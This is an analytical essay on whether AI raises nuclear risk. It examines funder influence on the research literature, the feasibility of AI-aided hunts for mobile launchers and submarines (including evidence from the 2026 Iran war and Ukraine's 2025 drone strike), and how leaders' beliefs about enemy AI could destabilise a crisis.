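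Estimates of the loss differ. Toma estimates that MacArthur supplied about $15 million a year, roughly a third of private nuclear funding. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* puts the loss at half. Toma's estimate seems more reliable because it comes from a grants database, while the other figure comes from a page that invites donations to a nuclear fund.

Toma expected most of the gap to close because a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give about $10 million a year. By December 2022 Longview had changed its budget to "to be determined" while it looked for donors, according to an update to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview and two other backers pledged $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios's *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million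 a year for nuclear work of all kinds, and Carnegie and Longview might have spent some of it on the subject anyway.

Funding for AI in particular is smaller still. The Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation was $1 million a year across several subjects. The three grants on Carnegie's lists that mention AI add about $0.7 million a year if each lasts two years. Publicly recorded AI funding has therefore replaced only a small part of what MacArthur used to give. Governments and AI companies may be spending more without announcing it.

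Scarce funding could also distort research. The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications for 12 grants, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. MacArthur's evaluators found that most of the established organisations it had supported worried about keeping up their work. Funders' priorities also shift. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that "fashions change in grant making". A nuclear specialist who needs money has a good reason to mention AI in an application if the call for proposals names it. This would increase the amount of research on AI without determining its findings.

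### Do funders ask only about harm?

Money and publicity could make the literature more alarming in at least four ways. Funders may choose questions that are likely to produce alarming answers, and authors may slant their conclusions to please funders. Journals and newspapers may prefer frightening results, and campaigning groups may need a threat to campaign on.

Funders could push findings towards alarm by asking only about harm and funding few studies of possible benefits. Carnegie's record on this is mixed. It asked applicants how new technologies could "increase or reduce" the risks of nuclear crises, and it gave RAND and the Atlantic Council $500,000 to study whether such technologies could strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear build-up. But it described its grant on mobile missiles and submarines as "to assess the destabilizing impacts" of new technologies, which assumes they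 are destabilising. In the same announcement, James McKeon, a programme officer, described advanced technologies as "complicating and increasing the risks of nuclear conflict".

Some push towards alarm is unavoidable, because a foundation that exists to reduce nuclear danger will pay people to look for dangers, much as a cancer charity pays people to look for carcinogens. Researchers who find none can still say so. But if nobody pays for an equally thorough search for benefits, the literature will lean towards alarm even when every study is honest.

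In explaining its AI training grant, Carnegie Corporation of New York says that most nuclear experts outside government "lack the technical fluency" to assess how AI will affect deterrence (*Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, 2025). Carnegie may have overstated the need for training to justify the grant. If its description is accurate, though, experts could overestimate or underestimate the risk even without pressure from funders.

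### What nuclear analysts say about their funders

Outsiders can't easily tell when analysts have shaded their conclusions, because they would need to know what the analysts believe. The best evidence comes from interviews by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, whose peer-reviewed study appeared in December 2022. They examined 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. According to their summary of the study, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, all 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear arms, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison.

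Most of the analysts interviewed admitted to censoring themselves to avoid offending current or future funders. Outright censorship was rare, but one analyst said a major funder's intervention had ended an entire project. Another said that a think tank had gone bankrupt after a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons withdrew its money, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023). A grant manager at a company that helps build nuclear weapon systems said its grants were meant to improve the company's image and make recipients think twice before criticising it. The manager would go elsewhere for "substantial, solid analysis".

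Egeland and Pelopidas consider selection more important than either kind of censorship. Funders may have little say over a particular report, but they largely decide which institutes grow and which questions researchers ask.

The study has limits. Most think tanks don't publish the exact size of donations, and some of the 45 get only a small part of their budget from governments or contractors with a stake in nuclear weapons. People who agree to an interview about conflicts of interest may be more troubled by them than their colleagues are. Egeland and Pelopidas do not claim that everyone who takes such money does biased work, and they say they rely on much of that work themselves.

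The study is good evidence that money influences nuclear analysis, but it gives sceptics no support for the idea that this influence produces too much alarm about AI. The analysts worried that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. If the same pressure affects work on AI, it should discourage conclusions that defence ministries and arms makers dislike, such as a finding that a new warning system makes accidental war more likely. It would do much less to discourage warnings about Chinese or Russian AI.

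### Why a negative literature does not prove bias

If editors prefer frightening results, there should be reassuring studies that went unpublished or unnoticed. Newspapers clearly have some preference for alarm, since several headlines about Payne's simulated crises were more alarming than the data. There is much less evidence about academic journals.

Lin's literature search, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, comes closest to measuring the literature's tone. On 26 February 2025 Lin used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the internet, to look for works published since 2022 containing the terms "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear weapons". The search returned several hundred works, and their sentiment about AI in nuclear weapons systems appeared "predominantly negative", mostly because of worries about strategic stability and about accidental or inadvertent escalation.

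Before judging the tone, Lin excluded articles that the US military had written or that described its views, and disregarded the use of AI in arms control and verification. Works in both categories would probably have been more favourable to AI, so leaving them out makes the literature look more negative than it is. Lin doesn't say how many works were positive or negative, or how the tone was assessed, and repeating the search might give different results. These would be serious faults in a study of bias, but Lin uses the search only to introduce the subject.

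A careful count of alarming findings wouldn't show bias either, since a real danger would also produce mostly alarming findings. To infer bias from the tone of the research, one would have to know what the studies would have found without the influence of funding and publicity.

Suppose that a share s of all completed studies reach alarming conclusions, and that journals are k times as likely to publish those as reassuring ones. The alarming share of the published literature is then

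ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If 80% of published studies are alarming and journals have no preference, then 80% of all studies are alarming. If journals are four times as likely to publish an alarming study, then only half of all studies are. Someone who reads only the published work can't tell which is the case. Researchers could find out by registering their studies in advance, so that others could count the ones that were never published. This would be easy for experiments with language models, which cost little to run and are easy to abandon when the results are dull.

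### Campaigns and circular evidence

Campaigners who need a threat would be likely to produce material more dramatic than the research behind it, and to concentrate on whichever danger is easiest to film. There is some sign of this in *Artificial Escalation*, a fictional film by the Future of Life Institute in which AI enters nuclear command systems "with terrifying results". The institute also funds research, and a funder that wants science to support advocacy has a stake in the findings. In 2022 the institute offered at least $3 million for studies of the consequences of nuclear war, a subject separate from AI, and declared an urgent need for "new science and advocacy" that could compel policymakers to act, according to its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022).

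However, the work the institute funds is not uniformly pessimistic. It partnered with the Federation of American Scientists on the February 2026 meeting on AI and nuclear risk, where participants also considered how AI could reduce the danger. The donor appeal for Longview's fund is also moderate. It lists AI among the new risks but describes technological change as "not inherently destabilising".

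Circular evidence, in which a funder cites the concerns of a group it funds, may be a bigger problem than dramatic films. Singer mentions the Doomsday Clock as a sign of how far the fear has spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. In January 2026, Carnegie cited the Bulletin's concern about nuclear risk and disruptive technologies to explain why its new grants were needed. Four months earlier, Carnegie's board had approved $825,000 in general support for the Bulletin (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). The Bulletin also has a $315,975 grant for articles on how AI developers gain power, including in military systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025).

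This is not improper, and the Bulletin's judgement may be right. But the clock's setting is a panel's opinion, and a foundation that helps fund the panel's host does not add an independent opinion by citing it. The same January list included $500,000 for ReThink Media to develop "data-driven narratives" for safer nuclear policies and $300,000 for the Outrider Foundation to train journalists who cover nuclear issues. A reader who sees the same warning in a think-tank report, a newspaper and a foundation's press release may therefore be getting it from people with a common funder.

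### Interests in reassurance

The ten funders on Singer's list don't all benefit from alarm. A defence ministry usually wants the public to worry about the enemy's AI and feel comfortable with the ministry's own. Companies that sell warning software need customers who trust it. AI companies want military contracts and light regulation, so they have a reason to play down the risk, although warning that their product could start a nuclear war also advertises its power. Nobody can predict from the list whether the findings would lean towards alarm or reassurance without knowing which interest prevailed in a given grant.

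Carnegie, one of those funders, also supported Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which gives several reasons to think that the link between AI and nuclear risk is exaggerated. A single article can't show that Carnegie's grants have no influence on their recipients, but it does rule out the crude version of the charge, that such a funder would not pay for doubts about the danger.

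Sceptics also have outlets and interests. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supports the magazine that published Singer's article, and the center's founder and director is the magazine's editor-in-chief, according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*. The center is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so it is unlikely to favour playing down the dangers of AI. Singer is a managing partner of Useful Fiction, a company that specialises in "strategic narrative", and a strategist at New America, a think tank that received $400,000 in the January 2026 round for work on stopping escalation after a first nuclear strike. Nothing indicates that Singer is involved in that project. An article that contradicts a popular fear can win readers, as an alarming one can.

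None of this refutes Singer, but the grants he lists don't show that the people who received them are wrong. Motives should matter most where readers have to take an author's word. Payne's rules and scores were open enough for critics to find the weaknesses without knowing who funded the work. Readers have to rely much more on trust when an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, so it is reasonable to ask who pays that expert's salary.

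### Comparing conclusions by funder

Researchers could test the stronger charge directly. They would collect every report on AI and nuclear risk published over several years, remove the names of authors and funders, and have at least two people independently rate each conclusion as alarming, neutral or reassuring. They would then match the ratings to the funders, grouped into defence ministries and arms makers, AI companies, foundations that work to reduce risk, and no outside funding. They would have to compare reports on the same pathway, because studies of automated launch and missile maintenance should reach different conclusions whoever funds them.

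If 80% of reports with one kind of funding were alarming and 60% of those with another, the test would need only about 80 reports in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Lin's search returned several hundred results, so there may be enough material, though many of them are probably short commentaries with no particular funder.

Poor disclosure would be a bigger obstacle. An article on arms-industry money in Responsible Statecraft (2021) noted that some think tanks don't name their funders, and that most of the others give no figures for individual programmes. Its authors conceded that they did not know how the money had influenced the work.

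Even a clear difference between the groups would have two possible explanations. Funders might change what researchers conclude, or they might choose researchers who already agree with them. One way to separate the two is to follow the same researchers as they move between funders. A better way would be to compare the consortium's grant winners with the applicants who narrowly lost. The consortium received nearly 500 proposals for 12 grants, so some must have missed by very little, and many of those teams will have done the work without its money. If the winners later published more alarming conclusions than those teams, the grants themselves would be a likely cause.

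Singer cites no test of this kind, and the main works on either side of the dispute don't mention one. The closest equivalent is Freeman (2023), *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, which found a "clear correlation" between arms-industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish that one caused the other. Freeman's employer, the Quincy Institute, has since received $500,000 from Carnegie for its work on Eurasia.

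## Can AI expose hidden nuclear forces to attack without any automated launch?

A leader can keep sole control over nuclear weapons and still lose the ability to retaliate if an enemy finds and destroys them first. AI that helps an enemy find them therefore weakens deterrence no matter who has launch authority. Nikita Lalwani, who has studied AI and deterrence, described the extreme case to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez as a "splendid first strike", in which one state destroys a rival's entire arsenal. The attacker would have to know where every weapon was, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

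### Accuracy and sensing before AI

The worry is older than today's AI. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the computer revolution was undoing the methods states use to protect their nuclear forces. States put missiles in hardened silos, hide them, or build so many that no enemy could destroy them all.

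Better accuracy makes silos easier to destroy. Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. An attacker can also aim two warheads at the same silo. This used to be risky because, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a warhead that missed could still wreck the one behind it. Accurate warheads largely remove that problem, and two of them have a 99% chance of destroying the silo if they succeed or fail independently. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful, which would mean less fallout and fewer civilian deaths, so a leader might be more willing to consider a first strike.

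Better sensors threaten hidden nuclear forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could send their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press still called finding concealed forces a "major challenge".

AI plays a minor part in their account. The gain in accuracy came from better navigation and missile guidance, and AI is only one of several developments that they think compound it. If hidden forces are becoming more vulnerable, attributing the whole change to AI would overstate its effect. An estimate of its effect on nuclear risk should include only what AI adds to accurate missiles and good sensors.

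Ludvik accepts the trend but thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable hidden forces are. Lieber and Press analysed in detail how sensors could watch North Korea's roads, but conceded in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. Secrecy kept them from using recent evidence on submarines, so they relied on evidence from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

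### What a large lead in AI might add

Recent work gives AI a much larger role. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a big lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The article appeared in the same magazine and month as Singer's reassurance about automated launch.

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive because the attacker would need huge numbers of satellites, undersea drones and missile interceptors at the same time. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country might build them for a tenth of the present price, while its rival would still pay full price for each new silo or submarine.

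The evidence for that saving includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their total on research and development, and another 21% to 22% on administration. Even if AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of today's total. To bring the price down to a tenth, production would have to become three to five times cheaper. This may be possible, since some satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, but it is a further assumption.

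In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast, giving navies a century of military science every decade. Before the last of 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, detection technology would be 50 years beyond what one would otherwise expect at the end of the submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting timelines. The illustration leaves out research on quieter submarines, which AI would presumably speed up too.

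### Hunting one mobile launcher

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. Russia and China have nuclear missiles on such vehicles, while the United States, Britain and France do not. To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect, identify and track it, pass its location to a weapon, strike it and confirm that the strike worked.

Detection depends first on having a sensor in the right place. Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they get over land about 30% of the time, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for 2021 at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

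Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but they used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. They could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each surveys the ground at roughly a hundredth of the rate of the 2007 design, so continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. Building that many is no longer unrealistic, mainly because electronics and rocket launches have become much cheaper. AI can help by choosing which areas the satellites should image next.

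AI makes the most difference to identification. Analysts can't examine thousands of satellite images a day, but software can search them in minutes for anything shaped like a launcher. The difficulty is the number of other vehicles on the roads. Fetter and Sankaran cite a calculation in which a program that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers still produces about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. A second sensor could remove nearly all the false targets if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but both may mistake the same trucks for launchers.

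A program's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from a slanting angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%. Reporters covered the test in 2021, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Unfamiliar conditions are still a danger, though, because in a war the enemy partly controls the conditions a program faces.

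An attacker that has identified a launcher must keep watching it or find it again. Radar that detects movement loses a vehicle that stops. AI can combine sightings from different sensors and predict a route, but it can't see a launcher that has driven into a tunnel.

Software can also shorten the next step by matching the target to a suitable weapon and preparing the message in seconds. People still have to approve the strike, and the communication links have to work. After that, AI has little influence on how long a missile takes to arrive. After the strike, AI can compare images from before and after, unless smoke or cloud hides the result.

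Speed matters a great deal because of simple geometry. If an attacker last saw a launcher t hours ago and it can drive at v kilometres an hour, it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π(vt)².

The numbers that follow are illustrative. At 40 km/h, a launcher can be anywhere within about 1,257 square kilometres after 30 minutes, but only about 35 square kilometres after five. Cutting the delay to a sixth shrinks the area 36-fold. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover the larger area and two to cover the smaller. (Roads would limit where the launcher could go, so the real areas would be smaller.)

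However, AI can shorten only part of the delay. Suppose that 20 of the 30 minutes are spent finding the launcher, checking it and passing on its location, and that the missile then flies for ten minutes, which is about what Pimpale gives for a submarine missile on a low trajectory over 2,000 kilometres. If AI cuts the first 20 minutes to two, the total falls to 12 minutes, and the area the launcher could have reached falls to about 201 square kilometres. That is about a sixth of the area for a 30-minute delay, but covering it would still take at least eight warheads. An attacker could do better by correcting the missile's aim in flight or by keeping armed drones overhead, but the drones would have to survive the enemy's air defences.

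In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz also argues, though without calculations, that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough to destroy it, because it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Plans that assume simultaneous real-time tracking and striking place "a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

### Destroying all of them

A disarming strike has to succeed against every launcher, or nearly every one. If the chance of destroying each launcher is p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n of them is

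pⁿ.

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has about a 0.6% chance of destroying all of them. At 99% per launcher, the chance rises to only about 37%, and a 90% chance of complete success would require about 99.9% per launcher. On these assumptions, AI could make the attacker far better at hunting launchers and still leave a first strike close to suicidal.

Smaller forces are much less protected by their numbers. An attacker with a 95% chance of success against each of 20 launchers has about a 36% chance of succeeding against all of them, and this rises to about 82% if the chance against each is 99%. The Belfer Center brief likewise predicts that technology will widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, with the strongest still able to protect their forces.

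Missile defence helps the attacker too. If each launcher had one single-warhead missile and interceptors stopped four out of five missiles from the surviving launchers, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would be hit by as many warheads, on average, as one with a 99% chance and no interceptors.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The same satellites, software and communication links would serve the attack on every launcher, so the strikes could all succeed or all fail together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system works as planned and destroys each launcher with 99.9% probability. There is a 10% chance that the enemy has found a way to fool it, in which case it destroys only half of them. The average chance of destroying each launcher is still about 95%. But the chance of destroying all 100 is about 81%, compared with 0.6% if the strikes were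 independent, and there is also a 10% chance that about 50 launchers survive and can fire back.

The 0.6% figure is therefore not a safe basis for reassurance. For a given average, shared failures make complete success more likely, but they also make the worst outcome much worse. The result then depends on whether the enemy has fooled the system, and the attacker can hardly measure how likely that is. Fetter and Sankaran note that states may not practise all their countermeasures in peacetime, so good results against an enemy's exercises would not show how well the software would work in a war. Most leaders would probably not risk their cities on such an estimate, and Horowitz thinks an attacker would at least hesitate.

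### The search for launchers in Iran

The United States and Israel had a long opportunity to hunt mobile missiles in the 2026 war with Iran, though Iran's missiles did not carry nuclear warheads. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them. All sides used AI in the war.

In March, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60% of Iran's estimated 470 ballistic-missile launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, that after five weeks of strikes American intelligence judged about half of the launchers to be intact. Ynet's *US intelligence* gives an Israeli estimate that about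 25% were still operational, not counting buried launchers.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about launchers that were buried rather than destroyed. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* relays an April Wall Street Journal report that the attackers had destroyed or trapped underground more than half of the launchers, but that Iran could repair or dig out many of them. Trapping a launcher helps the attacker only temporarily in a long conventional war, but it might be enough in a nuclear first strike, because the attacker needs to prevent retaliation only until it can strike again.

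Estimates of the missiles themselves varied even more. In May, President Trump said that Iran had 18% of its missiles left, and in June he said 21% or 22%, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. Also in May, Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) cited classified American assessments of roughly 70%. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that by November, American officials believed Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, and that even the lower number was over half of the pre-war stock. Iran could build about 50 a month by then, so the November count does not show how many survived the bombing. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

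If Iran's launchers had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have failed as a disarming strike. Even on the Israeli figure of 25%, almost 120 launchers could still fire. The attackers had weeks to search and could fly drones over the country, whereas a nuclear first strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours. Iran's crews also gave away their positions whenever they fired, while a nuclear force might need to fire only once. But a nuclear warhead destroys a much larger area than a conventional bomb, so an attacker needs a less exact location. The war is good evidence that current AI does not make mobile missiles easy to eliminate. It doesn't show how much AI helped, because none of these estimates separates the effect of AI from that of aircraft, bombs and ordinary intelligence work.

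### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear delivery systems. It had smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks, and launched 117 of them at long-range bomber bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

Ukraine's security service said that people piloted the drones remotely and that AI kept some drones on a planned route to the target when they lost their signal. AI may therefore have made the attack more reliable. The bombers stood in the open on well-known airfields, so AI was not needed to find them, and the operation took about 18 months to prepare. The attack is better evidence that cheap conventional weapons can reach unhidden nuclear forces than that AI can expose hidden ones, although it is sometimes cited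 for the second claim.

Russia called the attack terrorism, and Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. Days later Russia fired a large wave of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, as it had before the attack, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. The same attack on a state that relied on a few aircraft to retaliate would have been far more dangerous. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, calls for a serious debate about conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, and the case for that debate does not depend on how much AI the weapons contain.

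### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

Submarines are harder to find than launchers because seawater blocks light and most radio signals within a short distance, so navies mostly listen for them. AI could help by picking out the faint sound of an engine from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships, and by working out where to search. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, set out to build large sets of ocean data and to train software by trial and error until it tracked better than people do.

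The software still needs a detectable signal. A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, for example, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect it from only ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected missile submarine from a few hundred metres. The best superconducting sensors, which exploit quantum effects, might do so from a few kilometres.

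Suppose a submarine patrols one million square kilometres of ocean. To cover the whole area, an attacker would need at least 3.5 million sensors with a range of 300 metres, or about 35,000 with a range of three kilometres. Even 35,000 would be hard to place, power and connect without the other side noticing.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space. Radar satellites can detect the surface traces of moving submarines in certain conditions, and laser satellites might find even stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather. The conditions for radar are narrow. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots raises no detectable waves, and a crew that wants to stay hidden can go deep and slow.

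Places that submarines have to pass through, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, are easier to watch. Horowitz says that sensors there could give early or even real-time warning of a submarine in transit. A row of 50 magnetic sensors, each with a range of three kilometres, could in principle span a strait 300 kilometres wide. But the sensors would show only that a submarine had passed, and a day later, at 5 knots, it could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres.

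The attacker would have to follow the submarine to stay in contact, perhaps with an underwater drone. Pimpale accepts that only drones could track submarines consistently, and expects AI to make drones much better at operating alone. But autonomy is only one of the problems. Over a 60-day patrol at 5 knots, a submarine covers more than 13,000 kilometres, and its nuclear reactor lets it speed up at any time. A small drone has to keep up on batteries, stay quiet enough to avoid detection and somehow report its position through the water. If it surfaces to use a radio, it may lose the submarine.

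For these reasons, Horowitz doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough to undermine missile submarines. Detecting even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that navies would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. This seems right for the next several years. The argument is weaker for the 2040s, when submarines now under construction will still be at sea, because AI could help engineers build better batteries.

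The risk also differs from country to country. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only one submarine on patrol. An enemy that could track it would threaten most of Britain's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States has several submarines at sea at any time, as well as silos and bombers, so tracking one submarine would matter much less.

### AI for hiding

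States that want to hide their launchers can use AI too, and they can defeat an attacker's AI by cheaper means. One is to build decoys, which are imitation launchers. If a state builds nine convincing decoys for each real launcher, an attacker that can't tell them apart needs ten times as many weapons. Another is to disguise a real launcher as something ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile nuclear missile in a vehicle that looked the same from outside as a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images would not have been enough to distinguish it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads.

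Several satellites together can also locate a launcher from its radio transmissions. Generative AI could produce large numbers of fake transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Crews can also communicate by cable or in very short radio bursts. Jamming can stop a radar satellite from seeing an area for a while, although it may also show the enemy which area to examine more closely.

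Researchers have found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a machine-learning program misidentify what is in it. The same changes often fool other programs, so a state can develop them on a substitute program without seeing the one its enemy uses. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this kind of attack, but nobody has found a change that fools every program.

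An attacker may also have no time to learn from mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot air-defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before the system worked against these missiles. In a nuclear first strike, the attacker would discover a problem like this when the defender's surviving missiles were already in the air.

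Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically mature and determined states can offset any weakness that machine learning creates in their forces. They wrote in 2024 and cited a study's claim that continued progress in deep learning was unsustainable. AI has kept improving quickly since, so their doubts about identification deserve less weight than their points about clouds, orbits and seawater. Their conclusion also concerns states like Russia and China. North Korea has fewer launchers and fewer roads to hide them on, though Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help it deceive American software.

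### How sure does retaliation have to be?

Most of these arguments assume that deterrence needs a second strike that is almost certain to work. China may have relied on much less. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled Chinese retaliation after hypothetical first strikes by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Such models estimate how many of the defender's weapons the attacker would find and destroy, and how many the defender could still deliver. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

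The latest model is for 2010, and China has since expanded to about 600 warheads, according to AI Frontiers, so the results do not describe its position today. But the results are evidence against the idea that any loss of survivability puts peace at risk. If China was content for decades with a force that might not have survived, a modest improvement in American tracking may not have changed much. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similarly optimistic view, that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack. Ludvik adds that stronger powers have several times considered disarming a small nuclear state but have never done it.

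In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu explains that China's deterrent depends on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the enemy must never feel confident that it could destroy everything, and that this uncertainty has to be high enough. Better surveillance would reduce it, and so would AI software that only seemed to improve targeting. If an American president believed a targeting program that reported 90% success but would achieve only 25%, China would lose much of the protection that uncertainty gives it, even though most of its launchers would survive an attack.

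## Can AI destabilise a crisis while humans keep the launch decision?

A targeting program can frighten the other side even if it does not work. Chinese planners cannot test American software, so they have to guess how well it finds mobile launchers and how much an American president would trust it. If they guess too high, they may change how they deploy and control their nuclear weapons, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

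AI could push human leaders towards nuclear use through fear of losing hidden forces, attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the speed of conventional war, and false intelligence. Real cases support some of the steps along these routes, but others rest on reasoning alone.

### Why belief can matter more than real vulnerability

Consider a leader in a crisis who puts the probability of an imminent attack at q. A precaution costs c whether or not the attack comes. If the attack comes and the leader has not taken the precaution, the extra damage is D. The precaution seems worth taking when

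q > c / D.

Moving missile launchers out of their bases does a country very little harm compared with losing them. If it does a hundredth of the harm, a leader will give the order as soon as an attack seems more than 1% likely. Launching first does far more harm, because the enemy will retaliate with whatever it has left. If it does nine-tenths as much harm as waiting and being attacked, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack before launching.

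Now suppose the leader comes to believe that the enemy's AI can find most of the launchers. The leader then expects more damage from waiting. If the expected damage doubles, the certainty needed to launch first falls from 90% to 45%. These numbers are invented, and no leader is likely to do this calculation in a crisis. But the calculation uses only the leader's estimates, not the enemy's real ability to find launchers, so a false estimate has the same effect as a true one.

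AI makes a rival's military strength unusually hard to estimate. Singer points out in AI Frontiers that analysts can count ships, planes and warheads and understand their physics, but can learn little about how a rival's software would perform in battle from the size of its data centres. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. They made these mistakes even though bombers and missiles are large enough for aircraft and satellites to photograph, and an imaginary gap in AI would be harder to disprove.

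*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that uncertainty can also make leaders more careful. An attacker who doubts its own software will hesitate to strike. But the defender may still prepare for the possibility that the software works. Both sides would then believe they were acting cautiously, but the defender's precautions could alarm the attacker.

### How states protect forces they think are exposed

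A state that fears an attack can protect its forces in several ways, with different risks. Launching on warning makes false alarms more dangerous, and delegating launch authority in advance lets more people start a nuclear war.

Dispersing nuclear forces early, by sending launchers into the countryside and submarines to sea, is probably the best way to keep them safe, but to other states it looks much like preparation for an attack. Building more weapons takes years, so it can contribute to an arms race without making a current crisis worse. It may even reassure a state by making its second strike more secure, so a growing arsenal is not by itself evidence that the next crisis will be more dangerous.

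Su and colleagues add that fear of AI used outside nuclear command may speed up its adoption within nuclear command. A state that fears missing a precise, stealthy strike may bring AI into its warning system before the software is mature.

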